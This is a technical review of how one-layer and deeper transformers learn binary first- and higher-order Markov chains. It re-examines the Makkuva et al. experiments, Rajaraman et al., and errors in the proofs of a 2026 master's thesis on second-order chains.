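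AdamW also changes which global minimum the network reaches. In the reduced model's coordinates, the average of those five runs lies near $(e,w)=(0.72,1.31)$. Gradient flow in the reduced model from a small start such as $(0.02,0.02)$ ends at $(1.46,0.16)$, where the feed-forward layer supplies only about 5 per cent of the score difference. The energy that gradient flow would conserve is 3.9 at that start and about $-1.4$ at the trained solution. The reduced model thus predicts the correct kind of solution for this chain, but not which solution training reaches or the path it takes.

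One simplification in the reduced model does hold up well. It gives all hidden units the same sign, whereas the trained networks have five of one sign and eleven of the other. When the position vectors equal $-\tfrac12\mathbf{e}$, the score difference is

$$e^2d\Big(1+\frac{w_1^2\,d\,r}{2}\Big),$$

where $r$ is the number of hidden units. The number of positive signs does not appear in this formula, because it only shifts both scores by the same amount, and the bias can compensate.

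Makkuva and colleagues then started the matrices at rank one, with embedding entries of equal absolute value, and trained without restriction. The matrices stayed at low rank throughout. This must happen if all the starting matrices share the direction $\boldsymbol\alpha$ of the embedding, as they do in the reduced model, because every vector in the network is then a multiple of $\boldsymbol\alpha$. The gradient for $\mathbf{W}_1$ is a sum of products of a column with the row $\mathbf{y}_n^\top$, so each of its rows is a multiple of $\boldsymbol\alpha$, and similar reasoning works for the other matrices. AdamW also preserves the pattern if the entries of $\boldsymbol\alpha$ have equal absolute values, because it then rescales all entries in a row of $\mathbf{W}_1$ by the same factor.

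A run that starts exactly on the rank-one pattern can't show whether the pattern is stable, because it could stay there even if a small perturbation would drive it away. The runs from Gaussian starts are more informative, since they begin away from the pattern and approach it.

### A different starting point

Makkuva and colleagues compared two initializations of the full tied model on the chain $(0.5,0.8)$ to test whether small starting values also cause the failure for $p+q>1$. With Gaussian weights of standard deviation 0.02, the average loss settles at the unigram loss of 0.666. The proposed initialization sets every entry of $\mathbf{e}$ to 0.5, of $\mathbf{W}_1$ to 1 and of $\mathbf{W}_2$ to $-1$, and with it the average loss falls to the bigram loss of 0.619.

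The proposed start is far from a good solution. Take $d=4$, no layer normalisation, and position vectors and bias near zero. After a 1, each of the 16 hidden units receives $4\times0.5=2$, and $\mathbf{W}_2$ subtracts their sum, 32, from every entry of the embedding. The score is therefore

$$4\times0.5\times(0.5-32)=-63 .$$

The network initially assigns almost all the probability after a 1 to a 0. Since a 1 follows one time in five, the initial loss is about 5.3 nats, eight times the unigram loss. The feed-forward layer already reverses the direct path, a step that networks starting from small weights fail to learn, so training only has to weaken this reversal, which is much too strong. In the reduced model, the corresponding trajectory runs from $(1,-4)$ to about $(0.22,-3.88)$, so the embedding shrinks to about a fifth of its size and the feed-forward weights hardly change.

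This experiment shows that the tied network can reach the bigram solution through ordinary training, so its failure from the standard initialization is a failure of optimization. The new initial weights are much larger than the standard ones and their signs follow a deliberate pattern, but the experiment does not show which of these differences is responsible. A third initialization with equally large weights and random signs would separate the two effects.

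The choice of chain also makes the test weaker than it could be. From this start, the reduced model predicts success on $(0.5,0.8)$ but failure on $(0.2,0.3)$. The local minima that would trap the reduced model on $(0.2,0.3)$ are saddles in the full model, so a full network with some randomness in its other weights should slow down near the unigram loss and then escape. A run on $(0.2,0.3)$ from the same start could show which prediction is correct.

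The experiment does not test the guideline that Makkuva and colleagues give for data with an unknown switching factor, because their starting point lies outside the region that works for both kinds of chain. The point $(0.5,-1)$ lies inside that region. With $d=4$, it corresponds to entries of 0.25 in $\mathbf{e}$ and $\mathbf{W}_1$, $-0.25$ in $\mathbf{W}_2$ and $-0.125$ in the position vectors. The embedding and feed-forward entries they tested are two to four times as large as these.

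### Number of runs and choice of chains

Makkuva and colleagues vary in how they describe the failure on $(0.5,0.8)$. In the 2024 version, they write that one-layer models "often" or "typically" converge to the bad local minimum, and in the abstract of the 2025 version, they write that such models often become trapped. They do not give the share of runs that fail, and three or five repetitions would give only a rough estimate of it. If all five runs got stuck, the true failure rate could still be as low as 55 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and with three out of three it could be as low as 37 per cent.

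The theory predicts that, for small starting values, the outcome for tied models switches as $p+q$ passes 1. These runs do not confirm that the switch happens at 1, because the two chains have sums of 0.5 and 1.3 and would look the same if it happened at 0.8 or 1.2. Chains with sums of 0.9 and 1.1 would narrow this down. For roughly equal shares of 0s and 1s, their unigram and bigram losses differ by about 0.005 nats, which is large enough to measure with millions of test symbols.

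A related gap is that Makkuva and colleagues describe the hyperparameter search for the chain $(0.2,0.3)$ and then apply "the same weight-tied setting" to $(0.5,0.8)$. The local minimum exists for every vector length, but network size could affect the chance of starting in the region that leads to it, and the measurements inside the stuck model are only for $d=4$.

These experiments take little compute to repeat, and the code for both papers is public. Bond1995's GitHub repository *Markov* contains the full transformer, a simplified version without layer normalisation, a version that saves the weights during training, and a three-parameter model that imitates a rank-one start. Readers can compare the first two to check whether layer normalisation affects the outcome.

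Independent researchers have so far extended this work more than they have repeated it. *Studying Transformer Behavior Under Markovian Input* (Soltan Mohammadi, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, describes the first-order runs as closely confirming the theorems, but its own training runs use only second-order chains.

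## Higher-order chains: training runs and an attempted proof

In a first-order chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one, which the direct path carries to the output. Makkuva and colleagues also trained transformers on chains in which the current symbol gives no information about the next one, so the model has to use earlier symbols. These models ended at the unigram loss, even with untied weights and a switching factor below 1, unless the researchers limited how far back attention could reach.

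These results come from the February 2024 version of *Attention with Markov*. Makkuva and colleagues no longer mention higher-order chains in the abstract of the 2025 version, and its new subtitle refers only to single-layer transformers.

### Two interleaved chains

In a second-order chain, the next symbol depends on the last two. A binary second-order chain has four free probabilities, one for each possible pair. Makkuva and colleagues use a special case with only two, $p$ and $q$. They generate two independent first-order chains with the same $p$ and $q$ and alternate symbols from the two. If one chain begins 0, 0, 1, 1 and the other 1, 1, 1, 0, the interleaved sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.

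The next symbol $x_{n+1}$ then depends on $x_{n-1}$ and not on $x_n$. After $x_{n-1}=0$ it is a 1 with probability $p$, and after $x_{n-1}=1$ it is a 0 with probability $q$. Neighbouring symbols belong to different chains and are independent, so a predictor that uses only the current symbol can do no better than the unigram solution. For $(p,q)=(0.2,0.3)$ the unigram loss is 0.673. A trigram solution, which gives the correct probabilities from the last two symbols, has a loss of 0.545, the entropy rate of each of the two chains.

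All of this improvement has to come through attention, because the direct path and the feed-forward layer see only the current position. One attention layer is enough in principle, as a construction that is not in the paper shows. Place the position vectors at equal steps around a circle, and let the query matrix turn each one back by a step. The inner product of query and key is then largest at position $n-1$, and if the matrices are large enough, softmax puts nearly all the weight there. Let $\mathbf{e}$ point at right angles to the circle, and let $\mathbf{W}_O\mathbf{W}_V$ multiply it by a factor $g$. With tied weights the score is approximately

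$$b+\|\mathbf{e}\|^2x_n+g\,\|\mathbf{e}\|^2x_{n-1}.$$

If $\|\mathbf{e}\|^2$ is tiny and $g\|\mathbf{e}\|^2=2.23$, the current symbol has almost no influence and the previous one has the influence that the chain $(0.2,0.3)$ requires. Excluding the first position, which has no previous symbol, the loss can therefore get arbitrarily close to 0.545. When a one-layer model stays at 0.673, training has failed to find a solution that the architecture can represent.

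### Training with a mask window

Makkuva and colleagues trained the full architecture, including layer normalisation, both with and without weight tying. With ordinary causal attention, in which each position can attend to all earlier ones, the models predicted the overall symbol frequencies even for $(0.2,0.3)$, although tied and untied models both succeed on the corresponding first-order chain. Searching over training and architecture settings did not help, and neither did adding layers.

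Restricting attention did help. The researchers changed the sum in the attention layer so that it covers only the last $W$ symbols, including the current one:

$$\mathbf{y}_n=\mathbf{x}_n+\mathbf{W}_O\sum_{i=n-W+1}^{n}\mathrm{att}_{n,i}\,\mathbf{W}_V\,\mathbf{x}_i .$$

With a mask window $W$ of up to about 50, the one-layer model reached the entropy rate. At $W=40$ it correctly assigned probability 0.2 to a 1 when $x_{n-1}$ was 0. At $W=100$ it assigned 0.4, the overall share of 1s, at almost every such position. The window does not have to match the order of the chain, since the model succeeded at $W=40$ with a window twenty times as long as the dependence it had to learn.

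For orders above 2, Makkuva and colleagues interleaved $m$ independent chains, so that the next symbol depended only on the one $m$ places before it. The models again failed with full causal attention and succeeded with a short attention window. The largest window that worked did not seem to change with the order.

### Why a wide window weakens the signal

The paper does not explain the effect of the window, but the following calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests a reason. When training starts from small weights, the inner products of queries and keys are close to zero, so softmax spreads attention almost evenly over the window. The layer then passes on the plain average of the last $W$ symbols. How much this average helps predict the next symbol depends mainly on the covariance between the two.

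In the interleaved chain, symbols an odd number of places apart are independent. Symbols $2j$ places apart have covariance $\pi_0\pi_1(1-p-q)^j$, which for $(0.2,0.3)$ is $0.24\times0.5^j$. The useful contributions are therefore $0.12$, $0.06$, $0.03$ and so on, which add up to 0.24. The average divides this sum by $W$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(x_{n+1},\ \frac1W\sum_{i=n-W+1}^{n}x_i\Big)\approx\frac{0.24}{W}.$$

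| Mask window $W$ | Covariance of the average with the next symbol | Largest gain from the average alone (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| 40 | 0.0060 | 0.0045 |
| 100 | 0.0024 | 0.0017 |

With full causal attention over 1,024 symbols, the covariance averages about 0.0014 across positions. In the first-order chain $(0.2,0.3)$, by comparison, the current symbol has a covariance of 0.12 with the next one, and the direct path passes the current symbol on undiluted.

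The last column of the table gives the reduction in loss if the model makes the best use of the average. At $W=40$ this is 0.0045 nats out of a possible 0.128, so the loss curve of a model that only averages still looks flat. To reduce the loss further, the attention layer has to concentrate on position $n-1$. Dilution slows this step too, because under even attention a small increase in the score of one position raises its weight by only about $1/W$ of that increase.

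The calculation also extends to higher orders. With $m$ interleaved chains, the useful symbols are $m$, $2m$, $3m$ places back and so on, and their covariances are again $0.12$, $0.06$, $0.03$ and so on. The sum is still $0.24$, so the diluted signal is the same for every order, provided the window covers several multiples of $m$. If dilution limits the window, the limit should not depend on the order, which is what Makkuva and colleagues observed.

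The limit should, however, depend on the chain. For $(0.5,0.8)$ the covariances alternate in sign and add up to about $-0.055$, so the signal is less than a quarter as strong as for $(0.2,0.3)$. If the limit shrinks in proportion, it should fall from about 50 to about 11. The paper shows window results only for $(0.2,0.3)$.

The calculation does not predict where the limit lies. The signal falls smoothly as $W$ grows, while the trained models switch from success to failure over a fairly narrow range of $W$. A fixed number of training steps could produce such a switch if learning takes longer with wider windows and those runs end before the model has learned. In that case, longer training would raise the limit.

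### Slow saddle or local minimum

Makkuva and colleagues describe the failed models as having reached a bad local minimum like the one for first-order chains. Their theorems do not cover second-order data, and a similar approximation of the loss gives a different picture. Set the position vectors to zero, switch off the feed-forward layer and leave out layer normalisation. For small weights, the loss for $(0.2,0.3)$ is then roughly

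$$L\approx H(\pi)-\frac{0.24}{W}\;\mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{W}_O\mathbf{W}_V\,\mathbf{e}.$$

This formula has no term for the direct path because neighbouring symbols are independent. We can choose arbitrarily small weights that make the product on the right positive, which lowers the loss. The unigram solution with $\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{e}=0$ and $\mathbf{W}_O=0$ is therefore a saddle, with tied or untied weights.

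This saddle is much flatter than the one in the first-order model, because the loss falls with the product of four small factors instead of two small vectors. A toy version replaces each factor with a single number and lets all four grow together from 0.1 to 1 under gradient flow. This takes about 8,250 units of time with the coefficient for $W=40$ and about 20,600 with the coefficient for $W=100$. The same growth takes about 19 units in the untied first-order model with $(0.2,0.3)$. Smaller starting values widen the difference, because the escape time grows with the inverse square of the starting value here but only with its logarithm in the first-order model.

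AdamW rescales small gradients, so these times do not apply to the actual runs, but it cannot separate a weak gradient from noise. In a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 symbols, the measured covariance of neighbouring symbols typically differs from its true value of zero by about 0.0032. The direct path passes this noise to the embedding at full strength. Attention contributes a smaller signal, 0.0024 at $W=100$, and multiplies it by $\mathbf{W}_O\mathbf{W}_V$, which starts small.

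With tied weights, the saddle can become a local minimum if the position vectors differ from one another. In the first-order model, the curvature in $\mathbf{e}$ had one term from the variation of the position vectors and one from the covariance of neighbouring symbols. The second term is now zero, so the loss curves upwards if the position vectors vary in every direction, however slightly.

Suppose this variance is $c$ in every direction. For $(0.2,0.3)$, attention can outweigh it only if the component of $\mathbf{W}_O\mathbf{W}_V\mathbf{e}$ along $\mathbf{e}$ is more than $cW/2$ times $\mathbf{e}$. This threshold grows with $W$, so a wider window makes the minimum harder to leave. If the position vectors are drawn with a standard deviation of 0.02, the threshold is 0.008 for $W=40$ and 0.02 for $W=100$.

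This does not happen with untied weights, because with a sufficiently small $\mathbf{a}$ the position vectors add a negligible amount to the loss. Tied and untied models both failed in the experiments, so a slow escape is the more likely common cause. Layer normalisation, which those models had and the calculation lacks, would change the speed of escape by enlarging small embeddings. Rajaraman and colleagues succeeded with long training, which also suggests a slow escape, although their models learned in context and had more than one layer.

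### The four theorems for second-order chains

In a 2026 master's thesis, Soltan Mohammadi set out to extend the four first-order theorems to all binary second-order chains. Write $r_{ij}$ for the probability that the next symbol is 1 when the previous symbol is $i$ and the current one is $j$. The thesis uses the following chain in its experiments:

| Previous, current | Probability that the next symbol is 1 | Share of positions |
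|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.2 | 4/21 |
| 0, 1 | 0.9 | 4/21 |
| 1, 0 | 0.8 | 4/21 |
| 1, 1 | 0.6 | 9/21 |

Overall, 13 of 21 symbols are 1s, which gives a unigram loss of 0.665. A predictor that uses only the current symbol reaches 0.646, and one that uses both symbols reaches 0.541, so most of the information lies in the combination of the two.

To make the model tractable, Soltan Mohammadi replaces the attention layer with a fixed rule that adds a multiple $\delta$ of the previous position's vector to the current one:

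$$\mathbf{y}_n=\mathbf{x}_n+\delta\,\mathbf{x}_{n-1}.$$

The feed-forward and output layers are unchanged. This model no longer has to learn which positions to attend to, which is the step where training fails on the interleaved chain. Soltan Mohammadi states in the abstract that the thesis formally proves all four theorems, but several of the proofs contain errors. The checks below are not in the thesis.

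**The local minimum.** Theorem 2 of the thesis asserts that the tied model has a bad local minimum at $\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{e}=0$ for every second-order chain. To test this, set the position vectors to zero, switch off the feed-forward layer and let $\mathbf{e}$ grow slightly. The score rises by $\|\mathbf{e}\|^2(x_n+\delta x_{n-1})$, and the loss changes as follows:

$$L\approx H(\pi)-\|\mathbf{e}\|^2S,\qquad S=\mathrm{Cov}(x_{n+1},x_n)+\delta\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_{n+1},x_{n-1}).$$

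If $S$ is positive, the loss falls and the point is a saddle. With zero or constant position vectors, a local minimum requires that no such descent exists, and $S<0$ guarantees this. When $\delta=0$, the criterion reduces to the first-order one, which depends only on the covariance with the current symbol.

The theorem has no such condition. Its proof derives an expression for $S$, with a factor $\delta$ missing from one term, and then concludes that the Hessian block is positive definite without checking the sign of $S$. In the first-order proof, the assumption $p+q>1$ determines the sign at this step.

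The thesis's own chain is a counterexample. The pair 1, 1 makes up 9/21 of all positions, so the covariance with the current symbol is

$$\frac{9}{21}-\Big(\frac{13}{21}\Big)^2\approx0.045 .$$

For the previous symbol, the corresponding calculation is

$$\frac{4\times0.8+9\times0.6}{21}-\Big(\frac{13}{21}\Big)^2\approx0.026 .$$

Both are positive, so $S$ is positive for every $\delta$ above about $-1.72$. With $\delta=1$, for example, the loss falls by $0.072\,\|\mathbf{e}\|^2$.

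The stated bias is also wrong. Soltan Mohammadi keeps $\ln(p/q)$ from the first-order theorem, but in the thesis $p$ and $q$ stand for $r_{00}$ and $r_{01}$. With this bias, the model would predict a 1 with probability 0.18 instead of 0.62 for this chain, the loss would be 1.13, and the gradient would not be zero. The correct bias for this chain is $\ln(13/8)\approx0.49$.

As in the first-order model, position vectors that vary strongly enough can produce a local minimum even when $S$ is positive, so part of the theorem can still hold. Here the variance of $\mathbf{p}_n+\delta\mathbf{p}_{n-1}$ would have to exceed $2S/(\pi_0\pi_1)$ in every direction, a threshold of about 0.61 for the thesis's chain with $\delta=1$. Some sets of position vectors meet this condition, but the proof allows any position vectors, including zero.

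The theorem's conclusion holds for other chains without such help. For example, the interleaved chain with $(0.5,0.8)$ has covariances of 0 and $-0.071$, so $S$ is negative for every positive $\delta$.

**The global minimum.** Theorem 1 asserts that the tied model can represent every second-order chain. When $r_{11}\ge r_{00}$, as in the thesis's chain, Soltan Mohammadi switches off the feed-forward layer. The score is then a constant plus one amount if the current symbol is 1 and another if the previous symbol is 1. Such an additive score has three adjustable numbers and has to match four probabilities. That is possible only if

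$$\ln\frac{r_{00}}{1-r_{00}}+\ln\frac{r_{11}}{1-r_{11}}=\ln\frac{r_{01}}{1-r_{01}}+\ln\frac{r_{10}}{1-r_{10}} .$$

For the thesis's chain, the left side is $-0.98$ and the right side is $3.58$. The best additive score has a loss of about 0.643, closing only about a sixth of the gap between the unigram and trigram losses. This conflict does not appear in the thesis because its equations for the four pairs omit some terms.

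When $r_{11}<r_{00}$, the construction uses the feed-forward layer, but a single weight must satisfy two equations. Soltan Mohammadi subtracts one equation from the other and solves the result, which does not guarantee that either holds.

The theorem's conclusion still holds for most values of $\delta$. Unless $\delta$ is 0, 1 or $-1$, the sum $x_n+\delta x_{n-1}$ takes a different value for each of the four pairs. With vectors of length at least 2, constant position vectors can give the hidden units different thresholds, and a few such units can assign each value its own score. Theorem 3 then follows as before, by copying a tied solution into the untied model.

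Theorem 4 concerns the unigram solution without weight tying. Its Hessian still contains $p+q-1$, a term from the first-order chain that has no meaning for a chain with four transition probabilities. The correct term is $-S/(\pi_0\pi_1)$. With this correction, the argument for first-order chains also works here, and the unigram solution is a saddle whenever $S$ is not zero.

### The attention-only model

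Soltan Mohammadi also claims the global and local minimum results for a transformer without feed-forward layers, based on a construction by Rajaraman and colleagues (the thesis lists their paper under other authors' names). The model represents each symbol by a fixed one-hot vector, with a 1 in the place assigned to that symbol and 0 in the other. A single attention layer with fixed weights copies the previous symbol's vector into separate coordinates. The final score is

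$$b+c_0+c_1x_n+c_2x_{n-1},$$

where $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are linear functions of the output vector $\mathbf{a}$.

The thesis again asserts a bad local minimum at $\mathbf{a}=0$. In the original proof, the gradient is zero there because $\mathbf{e}$ is zero too, so the vector that $\mathbf{a}$ multiplies does not depend on the data. Here the one-hot vectors do depend on the data, and the gradient at the unigram prediction is

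$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_1}=-\mathrm{Cov}(x_{n+1},x_n),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c_2}=-\mathrm{Cov}(x_{n+1},x_{n-1}).$$

For the first-order chain $(0.2,0.3)$ these derivatives are $-0.12$ and $-0.06$, so gradient descent leaves the point immediately. The thesis sets the gradient to zero by treating the vector as constant.

This model is a logistic regression. The log loss is convex in the score, and the score is linear in $\mathbf{a}$ and $b$, so every local minimum is global. Training the embeddings and attention weights as well would make the problem non-convex, but it would not change the gradient with respect to $\mathbf{a}$ at this starting configuration.

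The thesis gives the correct global minimum for first-order chains, with $c_1$ equal to the required score difference and $c_2$ equal to zero. For second-order chains the score is additive, so the earlier restriction applies. This model's lowest possible loss on the thesis's own chain is therefore 0.643, above the entropy rate of 0.541.

### Training on a general second-order chain

Soltan Mohammadi trained a one-layer transformer with learned attention on the chain in the table, repeating the training with several random seeds. The model had one attention head and vectors of length 8. Each run took 200 steps of AdamW with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 16 sequences, each 200 symbols long.

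With a mask window of 2, the predictions closely matched the true probability for each of the four pairs. No additive score could match all four, so the network must have combined the two symbols through either the feed-forward layer or attention weights that depend on the symbols. With a window of 4, the predictions fluctuated moderately from position to position. With windows of 40, 80 and 100, they swung widely and did not settle at any value.

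Soltan Mohammadi notes that this differs from the earlier experiments, in which wide windows led to the unigram solution. But the thesis's conclusion describes the predictions in wide windows as drifting towards "stationary-like" behaviour, which contradicts the experimental chapter.

The difference between the two chains may explain why the new models did not end at the unigram solution. In the interleaved chain, the current symbol alone does not help predict the next one. In the thesis's chain, the covariance between the two is 0.045, and the direct path can use this signal whatever the window. A small model, tied or untied, should therefore leave the unigram solution quickly. If attention then contributed nothing, the model would settle at the best prediction from the current symbol alone, which is 0.5 after a 0 and 0.69 after a 1.

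The widely varying predictions do not fit this outcome either, and the runs may have been too short. They lasted 200 steps and processed 640,000 symbols, whereas the main first-order runs by Makkuva and colleagues lasted 8,000 steps. The learning rate was also ten times as high, which could make the predictions less stable. Soltan Mohammadi attributes the fluctuations to irrelevant older symbols, but the thesis gives no loss values to help separate these explanations. In a longer run, a loss that levelled off near 0.646 would suggest that the model had learned to use only the current symbol, while a continued fall towards 0.541 would suggest that the original runs had stopped too early.

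## Deeper models: escape from the unigram solution and the remaining plateaus

A deeper transformer repeats the attention and feed-forward steps, and each layer adds its result to the vectors it receives. It can represent every binary first-order chain, because one layer can copy the one-layer bigram solution while the others add nothing. In experiments, deeper models reach a bigram solution where a one-layer model with tied weights gets stuck. On higher-order chains, published results appear to conflict on whether depth helps.

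### A pause at the unigram loss

Makkuva and colleagues trained weight-tied models with one, two, four and eight layers on the chain $(0.5,0.8)$. (Their listed settings range from one to six layers, so the list may not cover this comparison.) The one-layer model stays at the unigram loss of 0.666. The deeper models also level off there, but after a few more iterations they drop to the bigram loss of 0.619. They report that models with two or more layers eventually reach the bigram loss whatever the switching factor, with or without weight tying.

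The height of the plateau suggests that the deeper models predict only the symbol frequencies for a while. They could be at a local minimum or passing close to a saddle, since both produce the same flat stretch. Makkuva and colleagues write in a caption that deeper models still have the local minimum but escape it more easily. In the main text, they suggest that escape is easier because the extra layers change the curvature at the bad minima.

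The paper does not make clear whether the deeper models, or the one-layer ones, used layer normalisation. This matters because the local minimum provably persists at any depth without layer normalisation, but the proof does not hold when layer normalisation is used.

### The local minimum without layer normalisation

The following argument is not in the paper. Take a tied model with any number of layers. Set $\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{e}=0$ and $b=\ln(p/q)$, and set $\mathbf{W}_O$ and $\mathbf{W}_2$ to zero in every layer. Close to this point the score is

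$$\mathrm{logit}_n=b+\langle\mathbf{e},\mathbf{p}_n\rangle+x_n\|\mathbf{e}\|^2+\langle\mathbf{e},\mathbf{r}_n\rangle,$$

where $\mathbf{r}_n$ is the sum of everything the layers add at position $n$.

Changing the input symbols moves each input vector by at most $\|\mathbf{e}\|$. The skip connections pass this change on, and each layer adds a small multiple of it. The vector $\mathbf{r}_n$ therefore stays within a distance $\eta\|\mathbf{e}\|$ of its value for the all-zero sequence, where $\eta$ shrinks to zero along with the matrices $\mathbf{W}_O$ and $\mathbf{W}_2$. The tangent-line inequality from the one-layer proof then gives

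$$L(\theta)-H(\pi)\;\ge\;\pi_0\pi_1\|\mathbf{e}\|^2\,(p+q-1-2\eta).$$

For $(0.5,0.8)$ the right-hand side cannot be negative while $\eta\le0.15$, so no nearby parameter setting has a loss below the unigram loss. The point is therefore a local minimum for any number of layers.

The extra layers do not change the curvature at this point either. Their contribution to the score contains $\mathbf{e}$ twice and a small weight matrix at least once, so its second derivatives are zero there. If depth helps a model without layer normalisation, it must do so further from this point, by changing the size of the region from which training converges to the minimum or the path of training.

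We can calculate part of this effect by switching attention off. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the difference between a position's vector when its token is 1 and when its token is 0, which starts as $\mathbf{e}$. A feed-forward layer with $s=\|\mathbf{W}_1\|\,\|\mathbf{W}_2\|$ adds to $\mathbf{u}$ a vector at most $s$ times as long, which can turn $\mathbf{u}$ by at most $\arcsin s$. The direct path keeps its unwanted sign until the layers have turned $\mathbf{u}$ by more than 90 degrees in total. If all $\ell$ layers have the same $s$, a model with $p+q>1$ therefore cannot beat the unigram loss when $s\le\sin(90^\circ/\ell)$.

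| Layers | Limit on $s$ in each layer | Limit on the sum of $s$ over all layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 1.53 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 1.56 |

For vectors of length 2 or more, layers only slightly stronger than this can reverse the sign. So each layer in an eight-layer model needs only a fifth of the strength that the layer in a single-layer model needs, although their total strength is larger.

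### Possible reasons for the escape

The table suggests one explanation for why deeper models escape, which is that many weak layers together may act like one strong layer. This would fit with AdamW, which moves the weights of all layers at the same time and at similar speeds. However, the layers would have to turn $\mathbf{u}$ step by step, and the gradient near the origin pushes each layer to shrink $\mathbf{u}$ instead. If every layer multiplies $\mathbf{u}$ by $1-s$, then $\ell$ layers multiply it by $(1-s)^\ell$, which stays positive for every $s$ below 1. At $s=0.5$, two layers leave a quarter of the original difference and eight layers leave 0.4 per cent, still with the wrong sign.

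The same obstacle appears if all vectors in the network lie along a single direction, as they do in trained one-layer models. A single number then describes the vector at each position. A feed-forward layer with $s\le1$ never reverses the order of two such numbers, and neither does a stack of these layers, so at least one layer has to pass $s=1$ by itself, as in a one-layer model. Depth can avoid this only if the network uses several directions. Makkuva and colleagues show loss curves for the deeper models but not their weights, so it is unclear whether these networks do.

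Layer normalisation could explain more. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. GPT-2 applies it before every attention and feed-forward layer and again before the output. If all weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02, the sum of a token vector and a position vector has entries of about 0.03, which normalisation enlarges roughly 35 times. The skip connection around each layer carries the vectors without this enlargement, so the layers gain influence relative to the direct path.

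For $d=4$ and 16 hidden units, the starting matrices have $s\approx0.014$. The enlargement raises the effective value to about 0.5, above the limit of 0.38 for four layers. Random matrices are unlikely to turn $\mathbf{u}$ in a helpful direction immediately, but a model this far above the limit may no longer lie in the region where escape is impossible.

The normalisation before the output also weakens the direct path. If $\mathbf{z}$ is the vector entering it, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of its entries and $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ the unit vector along $\mathbf{z}$ after subtracting the mean, a small $\mathbf{e}$ changes the score through the direct path by approximately

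$$\frac1\sigma\,\Big(\|\mathbf{e}\|^2-\tfrac1d\langle\mathbf{1},\mathbf{e}\rangle^2-\langle\hat{\mathbf{z}},\mathbf{e}\rangle^2\Big).$$

This is never negative, but it is zero when $\mathbf{e}$ points along $\mathbf{1}$ or $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$. In those directions the direct path no longer provides the margin the proof requires. The minimum may remain for some position vectors but not others.

If only the deeper models had layer normalisation, the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of depth. If the one-layer model had it too, normalisation alone cannot explain why one layer fails and two succeed, though it could still make additional layers more effective.

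A third possibility is that finite steps and random batches carry the weights out of the minimum. Under gradient flow the embedding decays smoothly to zero, but AdamW's steps remain large enough to keep the entries of $\mathbf{e}$ fluctuating, which maintains a small gradient for the other weights. As the embedding shrinks, the signal in that gradient gets weaker relative to the noise. In a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 symbols, the share of 1s fluctuates by about 0.004. This noise reaches the feed-forward weights through the position vectors, while the useful signal, which comes from the covariance of 0.071, reaches them through $\mathbf{e}$. When the entries of $\mathbf{e}$ and the position vectors are both about 0.02, the signal is almost 20 times as large as the noise. If only the entries of $\mathbf{e}$ fall to 0.001, the two are about equal.

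This noise acts on more weights in deeper models, but it is probably not the main cause of their escape because their plateaus are short. Noise usually takes a long and highly variable time to push a model out of a basin. The deeper models leave after a few additional iterations, while the one-layer model remains there under similar noise. More likely, the deeper models never entered the basin and only passed near a flat part of the landscape.

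No proof shows which of these explanations is correct, and Makkuva and colleagues list a theory of deeper models as an open problem. Soltan Mohammadi includes the role of depth among the findings to be extended in the 2026 thesis, but none of its theorems concerns depth. Training one-layer and two-layer models both with and without layer normalisation would separate the effect of depth from that of layer normalisation. Another useful test would be to start a two-layer model very close to the unigram solution. Without layer normalisation and with small enough steps, the model should stay there, so an escape would suggest that the optimizer was responsible.

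### Conflicting results on higher-order chains

Makkuva and colleagues found that extra layers did not help their models on the interleaved second-order chain with full causal attention. With a restricted mask window, extra layers hurt, because the widest window at which training succeeded narrowed as the number of layers grew.

Rajaraman and colleagues obtained much better results with full attention. Their two-layer models with one head per layer learned chains up to order 4, and their three-layer models learned chains up to order 8, the highest order they tested. They averaged the results over three runs for each order. They set out mainly to contradict earlier claims that a two-layer model needs more attention heads as the order grows, so their paper doesn't directly address the failure on the interleaved chain.

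| | Makkuva and colleagues | Rajaraman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training task | Fixed kernel | In context |
| Type of chain | Interleaved first-order chains | A random probability for every context |
| Training steps | 8,000 | Up to 25,000 |
| Sequence length | 512 to 2,048 | 32 to 1,024 |
| Vector length | 4 to 64 | 16 to 64 |
| Optimizer and learning rate | AdamW, 0.001 | AdamW, 0.001 |
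| Layer normalisation | Yes | Yes |

One group trained on a single fixed chain and the other in context. Rajaraman and colleagues' description of one experiment could also fit a single fixed first-order chain, but the first layer of that model learned to attend to the previous symbol. An induction head needs this attention pattern, which would be useless for a fixed first-order chain.

The chains themselves also have different structures. The interleaved chain gives no reward for partial progress, because a model gains nothing until it looks far enough back. Rajaraman and colleagues instead draw a separate probability, uniformly between 0 and 1, for each combination of the last $k$ symbols. A predictor that knows only the latest $j$ of them has to average over $2^{k-j}$ combinations. If all combinations are about equally common, the variance of its predictions around one half is

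$$\frac{1}{12\cdot2^{\,k-j}} .$$

Each additional symbol therefore roughly doubles the useful variation. For a second-order chain, the current symbol alone captures about half of that variation. Training on such data can progress in stages, whereas the interleaved chain requires one large step. This difference could explain the better results even if both groups had trained on fixed chains.

Training time may also matter, since Rajaraman and colleagues allowed about three times as many steps. Running the interleaved experiment for 25,000 steps would be a simple way to check whether the wide-window runs fail only because they escape a saddle slowly.

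Shorter sequences could have a similar effect to a mask window, because a model given 32 or 64 symbols initially spreads its attention over far fewer positions than one given 1,024. The paper lists the lengths it searched but not which one produced the main results. The length matters for judging those results. A binary chain of order 8 has 256 contexts, so each appears about four times in a sequence of 1,024 symbols. In a sequence of 32 symbols, most contexts never appear, so even the best in-context predictor can't learn much about the chain.

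The two groups' models may also differ in position encoding, but this is less certain. Rajaraman and colleagues use relative positions in their theory and architecture diagram, so attention receives vectors that depend only on the distance between two symbols. Such a model can learn once to look two places back and then do so at every position. However, their list of trained parameters contains a vector for each absolute position, the kind Makkuva and colleagues used. Both groups based their code on the same GPT-2 implementation, so they may well have used the same encoding.

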